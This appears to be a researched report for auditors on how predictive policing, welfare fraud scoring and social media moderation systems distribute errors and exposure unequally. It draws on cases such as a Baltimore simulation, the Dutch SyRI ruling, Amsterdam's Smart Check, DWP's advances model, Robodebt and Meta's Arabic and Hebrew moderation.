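- **Bias common to both methods.** The analysts worked from police records too. If both sent officers to the same over-policed areas, the comparison would show no difference.
- **More arrests in the same proportions.** If Black people make up 30% of 100 arrests under one method and 30% of 150 under the other, the proportions match, but Black residents experience 15 more arrests.
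- **Stops and searches that don't end in arrest.** A person whom officers question and release never appears in arrest data.
- **A slow feedback loop.** The trial compared days and did not examine how patrols concentrated over years of use. Because the methods took turns in the same divisions, crimes found on an algorithm day could also enter the records that analysts used later.

A finding of no significant difference also leaves room for a real difference too small for the trial to pick up.

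Other trials suggest that the loop may be weak where patrols rarely lead to arrests. Akpinar and colleagues describe a Pittsburgh trial in which police made 4 arrests during 20,000 hot-spot patrols, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Such patrols may create the opposite problem, because if they prevent crime, the records will show less of it and the next forecast may send officers elsewhere.

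### Three hundred days in Baltimore

Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that Lum would rather police kept to pins on a map than used predictive tools, because everyone can see where the data come from. But pins also depend on police records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using crime data from Baltimore, a heavily segregated city whose police began using predictive tools around 2018.

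The simulation covered 300 days from 1 January 2019 and used three methods: PredPol, a hot-spot map based on the past month, and a hot-spot map based on about a year. Each day the method assigned officers to neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in their assigned neighbourhood, so two officers had a 75% chance and three had 87.5%. Detected crimes were added to the data for the next day's forecast.

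Semsar and colleagues tested eight settings. They varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assaults) and whether the data also included reported crimes (each crime had a 40% chance of being reported). They ran each setting 20 times and measured accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detected.

On average over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in their average share of police in five settings, and in police relative to crime in six. The one-year map had the largest racial gap in most settings. PredPol spread police most evenly across neighbourhoods in six settings, and the one-month map spread them least evenly in all eight.

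The trends over time were less favourable to PredPol. The table gives the number of settings, out of eight, in which each measure got worse during the simulation.

| What got worse | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in average share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |
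| Share of crimes detected | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Inequality also grew faster under PredPol on most measures. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six settings. PredPol would come out ahead if accuracy were averaged over the whole period, but might not if it were measured only at the end. Semsar and colleagues did not extend the simulation because, over a longer period, it would be hard to separate changes in real crime from the effects of feedback.

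The direction of PredPol's bias depended on the crime data it used. With aggravated assaults only, it shifted police towards Black neighbourhoods, but with all crimes it shifted them towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. Most of the neighbourhoods that most often received a larger share of the police than of the crime were then white, including Mount Vernon and Canton, although Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighbourhood, was also on the list. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

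This shift explains some apparent improvements. Where the racial gap narrowed, police had at first been concentrated in neighbourhoods of one race and were moving towards those of the other. If they kept moving, the gap would close and then reopen in the opposite direction.

Several of the study's choices limit how far its results can be trusted. Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crime as all the crime that happened, so any bias in Baltimore's records carried over into the baseline they measured against. They gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, which leaves out the problem in Bogotá, and they assumed that patrols prevent no crime. Their 50% chance of detecting any crime in a neighbourhood also seems high compared with Pittsburgh's 4 arrests in 20,000 patrols, and would make feedback faster than it is in practice. Their racial measures average over neighbourhoods, not residents,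 so they don't give exposure rates per person.

Even so, an auditor shouldn't expect replacing forecasting software with a hot-spot map to end the loop, because the map also uses records that patrols help create.

### Who uses these tools in 2026

It is hard to tell which police forces still use place-based forecasts. When The Markup contacted all 38 agencies in 2021, 13 replied, and 11 of those had stopped using PredPol. A spokesman for the police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they didn't need to pay for a system "to tell us what we already knew". The other two still used it. The police in Decatur, Georgia, used it to help plan patrols, and the sheriff's office in Boone County, Indiana, used it for a general picture of crime.

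PredPol had by then renamed itself Geolitica. Those answers are now five years old, and there seems to be no current public list. Semsar and colleagues describe Baltimore's police as users of predictive tools, but that doesn't show which other forces use them. An auditor should ask each force directly about hot-spot maps and crime dashboards as well as products sold as "predictive".

### What to track over time

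To detect a feedback loop, an auditor needs the same exposure measurements for each area every month, starting before the software was introduced if possible, because a single comparison can't reveal one.

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Hours that officers spent in each area | Whether patrols followed the forecasts at all |
| Discovered and reported crimes, counted separately | Whether growth in the record comes from patrols |
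| Discovered crimes per patrol hour | Whether officers find more crime or just spend more time looking |
| Exposure rate for each group, with the direction of the gap | Whether a narrowing gap is about to reverse |
| Crime types, shifts and length of data window | Whether a change of settings moved the patrols |
| Victim surveys that ask where the crime happened | Whether reporting rates differ or have changed |

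Suppose patrol hours in an area double from 100 to 200 a month, and the crimes officers discover rise from 10 to 20 while the crimes residents report stay at 30. Total recorded crime grows by 25%, and a forecast based on it will rise. But officers still find one crime per ten hours of patrol, and residents' reports haven't increased, so the increase probably comes from the extra patrols.

Baltimore illustrates why the direction of the gap matters. If Black residents' exposure exceeded white residents' by 4 patrol hours per 1,000 people in January and by 1 in June, then fell short by 3 in December, an auditor who recorded only the size of the gap would see 4, 1 and 3. The June figure would look like progress towards equality when patrols were on their way to exposing white residents more.

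If a police force has no local victim survey, an auditor can at least look for areas with unusual crime records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's pattern of recorded crime with those of areas that otherwise look similar. An unusual pattern is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show that crimes are missing from the records.

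A police force can also get better evidence by sending a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen areas, much as the IRS audits some tax returns at random. These patrols would show what officers find in places the software rarely flags, so the force could check the forecasts against data that the forecasts had not shaped.

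## Welfare fraud detection: who is scored at all

Benefit agencies can't investigate everyone, so many use software to help decide whom to investigate. Unlike police forecasts, which identify places, this software usually selects people from a list of claimants. Because everyone on the list has applied for a payment, it is easy to overlook the earlier decision to check that kind of payment and not others.

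### From data match to investigation

An automated check starts with data matching, in which the agency compares what a claimant declared with other records, such as a tax file showing interest on savings the claimant never mentioned. Some agencies also combine many details of a claim into a risk score, which estimates how likely the claim is to be wrong. Staff then investigate claims with a mismatch or a high score. They may ask for bank statements, hold up a payment or visit the claimant's home.

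Officials first choose which programme to check, sometimes which district, and sometimes which claimants, such as new applicants. A model that treats claimants fairly still scores only claimants, so, as with the face-scanning cameras, equal error rates can hide unequal harm. Suppose two groups have 100,000 residents each, and an agency wrongly investigates 5% of the claimants in both. If one group has 20,000 claimants and the other has 4,000, the first has 1,000 wrongful investigations and the second has 200.

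The Resolution Foundation (2026), a British think tank, estimated that by April 2026, 26% of people below pension age and 54% of children would live in households on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Checks on Universal Credit can therefore be wide in scope and still not reach the other 74% of people below pension age.

### SyRI and the Dutch "problem districts"

The Dutch government's SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "system risk indication") was targeted by district as well as by programme. The Hague District Court (2020), ruling on the law behind SyRI, described how public bodies such as a city council, the tax authority and the employee insurance agency could jointly ask the social affairs minister to search their combined records for signs of benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law.

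In a project that began in 2005, before the SyRI legislation, officials in 65 municipalities compared the water use of people on social assistance with their registered living arrangements. From 2014, the legislation let SyRI draw on 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, permits, fines, health insurance and whether someone had to take a civic integration course. The court found it hard to think of any personal data that would not qualify.

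A search had two phases. A government data agency replaced names and addresses with codes and compared the records with a risk model. Each warning sign earned points, and rarer signs earned more. One sign was a couple on benefits who had registered at different addresses but seemed to live together. Anyone who scored above a preset total became a potential hit. The agency then restored the names of the potential hits and sent their data to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided whom to report as worth investigating.

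A report could stay on a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask to see it. The government had to announce each project in its official gazette but had no duty to tell the people whose data it used, even those it reported.

Between 2008 and 2014, officials used SyRI or its precursors in 22 projects. Of the 21 they completed, 19 targeted particular neighbourhoods. The minister said these projects aimed to improve living conditions there and to offer care to people who avoided it. Officials launched five more projects after the law took effect, including searches in the Rotterdam districts of Bloemhof and Hillesluis and in "vulnerable neighbourhoods" of nearby Capelle aan den IJssel. At the hearing, the State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The judgment gives no income figures for these districts, but Bloemhof and Hillesluis are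 in the south of Rotterdam, an area that is poor by Dutch standards.

The campaigners who sued argued that searching only these districts would uncover more irregularities there than elsewhere and so confirm the districts' bad reputation. The rules made this feedback loop possible, because agencies had to report what their investigations found and the minister could use those results, which included none from wealthier districts, to adjust the risk model.

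The searches probably found little. Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, cites a June 2019 newspaper investigation that reported SyRI had not caught a single fraudster since its introduction. Privacy First also reports that Rotterdam and other cities stopped using SyRI in 2019.

### What the Hague court decided

On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because it did not strike a fair balance between the aim of fighting fraud and the intrusion on privacy. The court accepted that the government had a pressing need to fight fraud, which the State put at 153 million euros in social security and between half a billion and one billion euros in welfare. It also refused to require proof that SyRI worked.

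The court's main reason was secrecy. The State would not disclose the risk model or the warning signs, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid them. The judges therefore couldn't check how the model worked, and people could hardly contest risk reports about them. The law also allowed agencies to combine a great deal of data without an independent body first checking whether a project needed it. The government did not appeal, so the ruling is final.

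The court treated possible discrimination as a reason to demand transparency, but did not find that discrimination had occurred. It saw a risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, for example against people with a low income or a migration background, and could not tell whether the safeguards removed that risk because the model was secret. The claimants had not invoked the Convention's separate ban on discrimination, and the court left their arguments under data protection law undecided.

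The court said that using SyRI only in problem districts need not be disproportionate in every case. A government that published its model, used less data and arranged an independent review might have answered the court's objections while still searching only poor districts. The ruling therefore settles much less about discriminatory targeting than people often claim.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

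Amsterdam wanted to avoid both secrecy and bias in its welfare fraud model, Smart Check. The model estimated which welfare applications needed investigation, a judgement staff had previously made. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It gave journalists the model's code and documentation and ran their tests on data it could not legally share. The journalists published the results in 2025 in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

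The model scored each application on 15 features and flagged those that scored above 0.56. None of the features was gender or ethnicity, though some could act as stand-ins for them. The original model looked biased by some measures but not by others.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
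| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model did worse for Dutch applicants on the last measure and for non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. This was a thoughtful choice, since that measure covers harm across the whole group, not only among the people flagged. But the group includes only applicants, so the measure leaves out residents who never apply.

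The city tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. In tests this almost closed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. It also widened the gap on one measure between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not tried to correct.

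From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on every incoming application, with real consequences for applicants. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem barely changed. Investigations rose partly because more than half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, whereas staff had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city shelved the project in November 2023, and the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the model as out of use.

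Lighthouse Reports had to rely on the city to run the tests, and the city could not reproduce all of its earlier figures. But the main findings match the city's internal reports.

Some opponents thought a better model would not have helped. The Participation Council, which advises the city on behalf of welfare clients, opposed the project. In an account republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Paul de Koning, a consultant who worked on Smart Check, saw it as progress towards a fairer welfare system, while Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, saw a risk to recipients' rights that no technical adjustment could remove. Research described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* suggests that many recipients share de Zwart's view, since a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised their trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

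This objection is about exposure, so equalising errors can't answer it. Supporters of Smart Check reasonably replied that staff already screened applications, so the model would replace one check with another and lead to fewer investigations. But investigations increased during the pilot, which weakened that argument.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) still runs a fraud model. New Universal Credit claimants wait weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The model scores these requests and refers the riskiest to an employee, who decides whether to pay. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts the number of people scored at about a million a year.

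DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is a fairness assessment covering requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares across groups how often the model referred people and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that staff refused to pay.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
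| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as accurate as referrals of UK nationals, so a test limited to people the model flagged would find no bias. But a group referred 2.27 times as often with the same accuracy also has about 2.27 times as many mistaken referrals per request. For people aged 55 to 65, whose referrals were less accurate, this ratio must be higher than 2.80. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for some groups and promised to retrain it.

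DWP could not test for bias by race, sex or disability as the law defines it, because too few of the people referred had answered its equality questions. An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes Amnesty International's complaint that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

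DWP argues that the alternative is to demand proof from everyone. The argument has some force, because all applicants had to attend a face-to-face meeting before the model existed. The model also finds fraud 2.9 times as often as random selection, which DWP measures by sending staff some low-risk requests picked at random. Legitimate applicants whom the model referred waited a median of one day, while other applicants usually got their money the same day.

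The savings are small, though. Trendall reports that over three years the model led staff to reject about 7,000 requests and saved less than £5 million, or at most about £700 per rejection. DWP credits its other controls with most of the fall in fraud on advances.

The model was still in use in April 2026. In August, the watchdog for European citizens' rights in Britain closed its inquiry, according to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). After seeing classified information from DWP, the watchdog was satisfied that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. The 2.27 ratio is compatible with this finding because other details of a claim can correlate with nationality. However, the ratio covers all non-UK nationals, and Europeans may fare differently from the rest.

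In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, with the results broken down by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the reply from the minister Lilian Greenwood, who gave no breakdown and said that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Her answer is consistent with DWP's use of the advances model, which sends requests to staff for review before payment. An auditor who counted only formal fraud investigations would miss those reviews.

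### Bank checks for three benefits

Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 sets its scope by benefit programme. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can order banks to search for accounts that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance and that show signs of ineligibility. Sullivan writes in *Benefits and banks*, an August 2026 article for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, that the likely signs include savings above £16,000, the limit for Universal Credit, and use of the account abroad for longer than the rules allow. Banks send DWP the holder's details and the reason for the match, but the Act forbids them to share transaction information.

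Big Brother Watch (2025) warned before the law passed that it would create "a second-tier justice system" for people on the poverty line. Banks must also search the same holder's linked accounts, and the search may catch landlords who receive a tenant's rent directly from DWP. DWP says it will destroy data on anyone who isn't the claimant. Sullivan adds that banks may interpret the signs differently, so a claimant's chance of being flagged could depend on where they bank. Auditors should therefore compare match rates between banks as well as between groups of claimants.

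The checks have started on a small scale. In a written answer on 2 November (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026), Greenwood confirmed that DWP had issued its first notice as part of a test, but declined to name the bank or the benefit. DWP expects the checks to eventually cover nearly everyone on the three benefits.

A week later, Lynch's *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* (2026) reported that the Chancellor had dropped a plan to let officials see the savings of people applying for Universal Credit. That plan may be separate from the Act's checks, which apply to accounts that already receive a benefit. Two days after Lynch's report, IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026) still described the bank checks as current.

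### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is the best-known example of a check whose findings claimants had to disprove. The government compared the earnings that benefit recipients reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

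Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses the job, and then receives benefits for 13 fortnights while correctly reporting no earnings. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so under the formula they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$13,000 in total. The formula applied to everyone, but it went wrong mainly for people with irregular work, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of a year.

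The recipient then had to prove the debt wrong, often with payslips from years earlier. Automation also raised the exposure rate. According to news reports in early 2017, the number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, so nearly nine in ten had paid something towards a debt with no legal basis. This suggests few people managed to disprove a claim before paying. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

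### Burdens that come before a decision

Agencies usually keep good records of refusals and debts. Much of the burden falls earlier, on people who may never receive an adverse decision.

| Burden | Example | What an auditor can count |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring without notice | SyRI combined residents' records | People scored per 1,000 residents |
| Investigation | Amsterdam staff could summon applicants and visit their homes | Investigations, and the hours each one costs the claimant |
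| Delay | DWP held up advances for review | Days without money, including the longest waits |
| Proof demanded | Robodebt recipients searched for old payslips | Documents requested, and how old they were |
| Claims not made | People avoid a benefit because they fear the checks | Share of eligible people who claim, before and after |

A median wait of one day means that half of the legitimate applicants waited a day or less, but it doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. A week's wait is serious for someone who asked for an advance because they had no money for food. DWP's fairness assessment also gives ratios without the number of legitimate requests that staff held up, so outsiders can't calculate the total delay.

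A suspended payment can be worse than a refusal because British claimants can appeal a decision on entitlement but not a suspension. They can only ask DWP to lift the suspension or seek judicial review. Sullivan reports that Child Poverty Action Group regularly hears of long suspensions. The bank checks could lead to more suspensions, although DWP must consider the other information it holds before suspending a payment.

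Claims that people never make are the hardest to measure, because those people leave no record with the agency. The Hague court thought it plausible that people who doubt that their privacy is protected would be less willing to provide data, but it had no figures. Britain's National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts "unfulfilled eligibility" at £3.7 billion a year, but that sum covers only people who already claim and receive too little because of their own mistakes. An auditor could estimate how much checks deter claims by surveying eligible people who don't claim, or by comparing take-up in places where checks began at different times.

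Checks can also keep people from getting a benefit in the first place. South Africa uses automated vetting to decide who is eligible for its Social Relief of Distress grant. The High Court found the system unconstitutional, and the government's appeal is pending, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

### Following the payments

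The usual defence of all these systems is that an agency can find benefit fraud only among people who receive benefits, so it must check the people it pays. The evidence largely supports this defence when it comes to which British benefits are checked. The National Audit Office reports that DWP overpaid 8.5% of Universal Credit in 2025–26 and 10% of Pension Credit, but only 0.2% of the State Pension. Universal Credit accounted for 68% of all overpayments. Leaving the State Pension out of the bank checks makes sense on those figures, even though DWP spends far more on it than on any other benefit.

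The defence is much weaker for SyRI's choice of districts. Dutch agencies paid benefits throughout the country, and SyRI also covered tax and labour law, which people break in wealthy areas too. To show that fraud was concentrated in the problem districts, the State would have needed results from similar checks elsewhere, ideally on randomly chosen households.

The losses a government chooses to look for also matter. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), estimated in 2025 that £46.8 billion of tax due for 2023–24 went unpaid, or 5.3% of the total. DWP's overpayments came to about £9.9 billion in 2025–26, or 3.2% of its benefit spending. Excluding the State Pension, they came to £9.7 billion, or 6.0% of the remaining spending. Both figures include mistakes as well as deliberate evasion or fraud, and the tax figure also includes unpaid bills. The comparison is rough, but it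 gives little reason to think that benefits lose money at a far higher rate than taxes. In the United States, the tax audits described earlier fell most heavily on low-income workers claiming a credit, while the largest underpayments usually came from hidden business income.

Better-off people also face some automated checks. British banks report the interest they pay to HMRC, which matches it against tax records. Part of the difference is what happens after a match. A taxpayer who appeals against an income tax bill can ask to postpone the disputed amount until the appeal ends, whereas a claimant whose benefit DWP suspends goes without the money while officials investigate.

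## Content moderation: which languages, countries and accounts are covered

A benefit check mostly burdens the claimant, but a system that moderates social media can both help and harm the same person. It deletes threats against them, and sometimes their own harmless posts. A platform that runs such a system in one language and not in another can therefore harm speakers of both, by deleting harmless posts in the first and leaving threats up in the second.

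### How a platform decides what to check

A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, such as posts that break a platform's rules and posts that don't. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), classifiers determine which posts stay up, come down or go to a human reviewer. The Board is a panel that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up to rule on its moderation decisions.

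Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes matching software that compares uploads with content Facebook has already judged to break its rules, and typically removes identical or nearly identical copies. It also describes classifiers that can catch violations nobody has seen before. They may leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or pass it to a reviewer. Reviewers also receive posts that users report, and software puts the most severe and fastest-spreading cases at the front of their queue.

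The balance between software and people depends on the rule being enforced. The table covers Facebook's removals in the European Union from January to June 2025, excluding advertisements and marketplace listings.

| Rule | Items removed | Share removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 511,000 | 71% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% |
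| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% |

A classifier covers only the rules, languages and kinds of content the company has switched it on for, so one that scans posts may not scan comments. Human review covers a language only if the company employs people who read it.

### Wrongful removals and missed abuse

Drawing on documents leaked from Facebook in 2021, MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reports that moderators in India never flagged anti-Muslim hate speech from a Hindu nationalist group, because Facebook lacked reviewers and filters that could handle Hindi and Bengali.

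A poor classifier can both miss abuse and remove harmless posts. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation in languages of the Global South, describes platforms making both errors, often in the same languages. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), which spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, calls such languages "low resource" because there is too little training data to build accurate models for them.

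An audit should measure both wrongful removals and missed abuse per user in each language. For example, a hypothetical platform might run a classifier on every post in language A but have none for language B, where reviewers check only the posts that users report.

| In one month | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Posts | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Abusive posts | 8,000 | 2,000 |
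| Posts checked | 4,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 2,000 | 10 |
| Abusive posts checked but left up | 2,000 | 10 |
| Abusive posts never checked | 0 | 1,500 |
| **Wrongful removals per 1,000 posts checked** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Missed abuse per 1,000 posts checked** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Wrongful removals per 1,000 users** | 5 | 0.1 |
| **Missed abuse per 1,000 users** | 5 | 15.1 |

Per user, speakers of A suffer 50 times as many wrongful removals as speakers of B, while three times as much abuse stays up in B as in A. An auditor who looked only at checked posts would find no difference between the two languages.

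To estimate missed abuse, the auditor has to draw a random sample of all posts still online, including those the platform never checked, and have fluent speakers read them. Abuse is rare, so the sample must be large. In language B, 10,000 posts would contain about 15 abusive ones, and a count of 15 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 8 to 25. To estimate wrongful removals, the auditor can sample removed posts. Counting successful appeals would be easier but would miss wrongful removals that nobody appealed.

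The table groups abuse by the language of the post, but the people it harms may speak another language. If all the abuse in each language targeted speakers of the other, users of B would face 20 missed posts per 1,000 people and users of A about 4. To find out who goes unprotected, an auditor has to record the target of each abusive post as well as its language.

### Facebook and Instagram in May 2021

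The best-documented case of unequal coverage by language is Meta's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Palestinians complained that Meta was removing their posts, and the Oversight Board asked for an independent review. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* in September 2022.

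BSR interviewed Meta staff and affected people, examined individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed Arabic and Hebrew moderation cases from Israel and Palestine. It judged Meta's internal data not good enough to publish in detail, so its report gives findings without rates. Meta estimated the amount of rule-breaking content only for whole markets, such as all Arabic speakers, so there were no estimates for individual countries.

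Both kinds of mistake occurred in Arabic and Hebrew, but Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user. Its systems also flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate before anyone reported them. BSR said this detection rate was higher largely because Meta's rules incorporate American law on terrorist organisations and because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

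Meta missed more abuse in Hebrew content, which BSR attributed largely to the lack of a Hebrew classifier and the loss of Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. This finding is less certain because Meta did not measure missed abuse and BSR relied on interviews and internal documents.

More rule-breaking in Arabic posts could explain some of the difference in detection. It would explain the wrongful removals less well, because those posts broke no rule. Still, a language with more violent content may also have more borderline posts that a classifier gets wrong.

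BSR's phrase "per user" describes an adjustment for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, which is not the number of people on the platforms. *Meta's Role in Amplifying Harmful Content During Genocide in Gaza*, by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, reports that over 65% of Palestinians and 87% of Israelis use at least one Meta platform. If BSR divided by population, dividing by users instead would raise the Arabic rate relative to the Hebrew rate by up to about a third. This estimate is rough because many Israeli citizens speak Arabic and the usage figures are more recent than the crisis.

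People caused several of the errors. A contractor added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, from search results while Israeli police were clashing with protesters there. Meta also penalized some users for posts it had wrongly removed, which reduced how many people saw their other posts. The penalties stayed if the user didn't appeal.

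### Placement and output bias in the same case

BSR also suspected that the Arabic classifiers made more errors on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the classifiers learned from the decisions of reviewers who may not have understood it. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. BSR presented these as probable causes for Meta to investigate and did not measure the error rates.

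The causes call for different remedies, as the table shows.

| What BSR found or suspected | Type of problem | Likely effect of fixing only this |
|---|---|---|
| No Hebrew hostile-speech classifier | Placement | Less missed abuse in Hebrew, but more wrongful removals |
| Too few Hebrew-speaking reviewers | Placement | Less missed abuse in Hebrew |
| Classifiers misread Palestinian Arabic | Output bias | Fewer wrongful removals of Palestinian posts |
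| Reviewers don't know the dialect | Output bias | Fewer wrongful removals, and better training data |
| Rules on terrorist groups cover more Palestinian speech | Choice of rule | Fewer removals, including some that were correct under the old rule |

The last row resembles the American tax agency's decision to look for overclaimed credits instead of unpaid tax. Hamas governed Gaza, and Meta's rule against praising listed organisations had no exception for praising what they did as a government. A Palestinian could therefore break the rule with a kind of political comment that an Israeli could post freely, and even a perfectly accurate classifier would remove the Palestinian's comment.

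Where a classifier is deployed also affects wrongful removals in Arabic, since it can make mistakes only where it runs. Perfect handling of the dialect would still have left people exposed to abuse in Hebrew, and adding a Hebrew classifier would not have restored any Palestinian posts. BSR's published findings don't show how much of the gap in wrongful removals came from where classifiers were deployed and how much came from poor handling of the dialect.

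BSR found no evidence that Meta or its employees had set out to benefit or harm any group. It did find "various instances of unintentional bias", meaning policies that look neutral but affect some people differently. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch, dozens of organisations accepted most of the review but disputed that the bias was unintentional. They argued that they had warned Meta for years, and that a bias becomes intentional when a company knows about it and leaves it in place.

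The two sides largely agree on the facts and differ over what "intentional" means. BSR looked for signs that Meta wanted to treat people differently, while the critics think it is enough that Meta knew and did not act. The critics' argument is stronger for anything Meta left unfixed after September 2022, when it had the findings in writing.

The joint statement also says BSR underestimated the Israeli government's role. It says Israel's Cyber Unit sends Meta tens of thousands of removal requests a year and that Meta has historically complied with about 90% of them. These requests are another way posts come under review, so an auditor should count them separately from classifier flags and user reports.

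### Meta's responses, 2022 to 2025

BSR made 21 recommendations. In its first reply, Meta (2022) promised to carry out ten and part of four others, said it would assess six, and declined one, a proposal to fund public research on how counterterrorism law applies to social media. Meta also announced it had launched a Hebrew classifier, and noted that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages because they need large amounts of data.

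According to the Middle East Institute, Meta acknowledged internally soon after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 that it wasn't using its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because there was too little data. An inventory that recorded only the classifier's launch would have wrongly implied that it covered those comments, at a time when moderating them was especially important.

Meta (2024) reported that it had added Hebrew moderation resources after the attack and improved how it routed Arabic posts to reviewers. It had also narrowed its rule on dangerous organisations, replacing a ban on "praise" with one on "glorification" and allowing more discussion of subjects such as elections and peace agreements. The rule change addressed a problem with the policy itself, which a new classifier or better dialect handling could not have fixed.

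The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* reported in August 2024 that Meta did not check the accuracy of its Hebrew moderation the way it checked its Arabic moderation. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta replied that it had "multiple systems in place" to measure Hebrew accuracy, including review by Hebrew speakers, but the internal documents showed no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew.

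In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as closed without further action. The count is generous, because Meta's definition of "complete" includes partial implementation. Meta had promised to carry out at least two of the 16 only in part.

The most important change was a system, launched in November 2024, that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritizes reviewers likely to understand it. It directly addresses the suspected output bias. Meta says it expects the system to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rates from before or after the launch.

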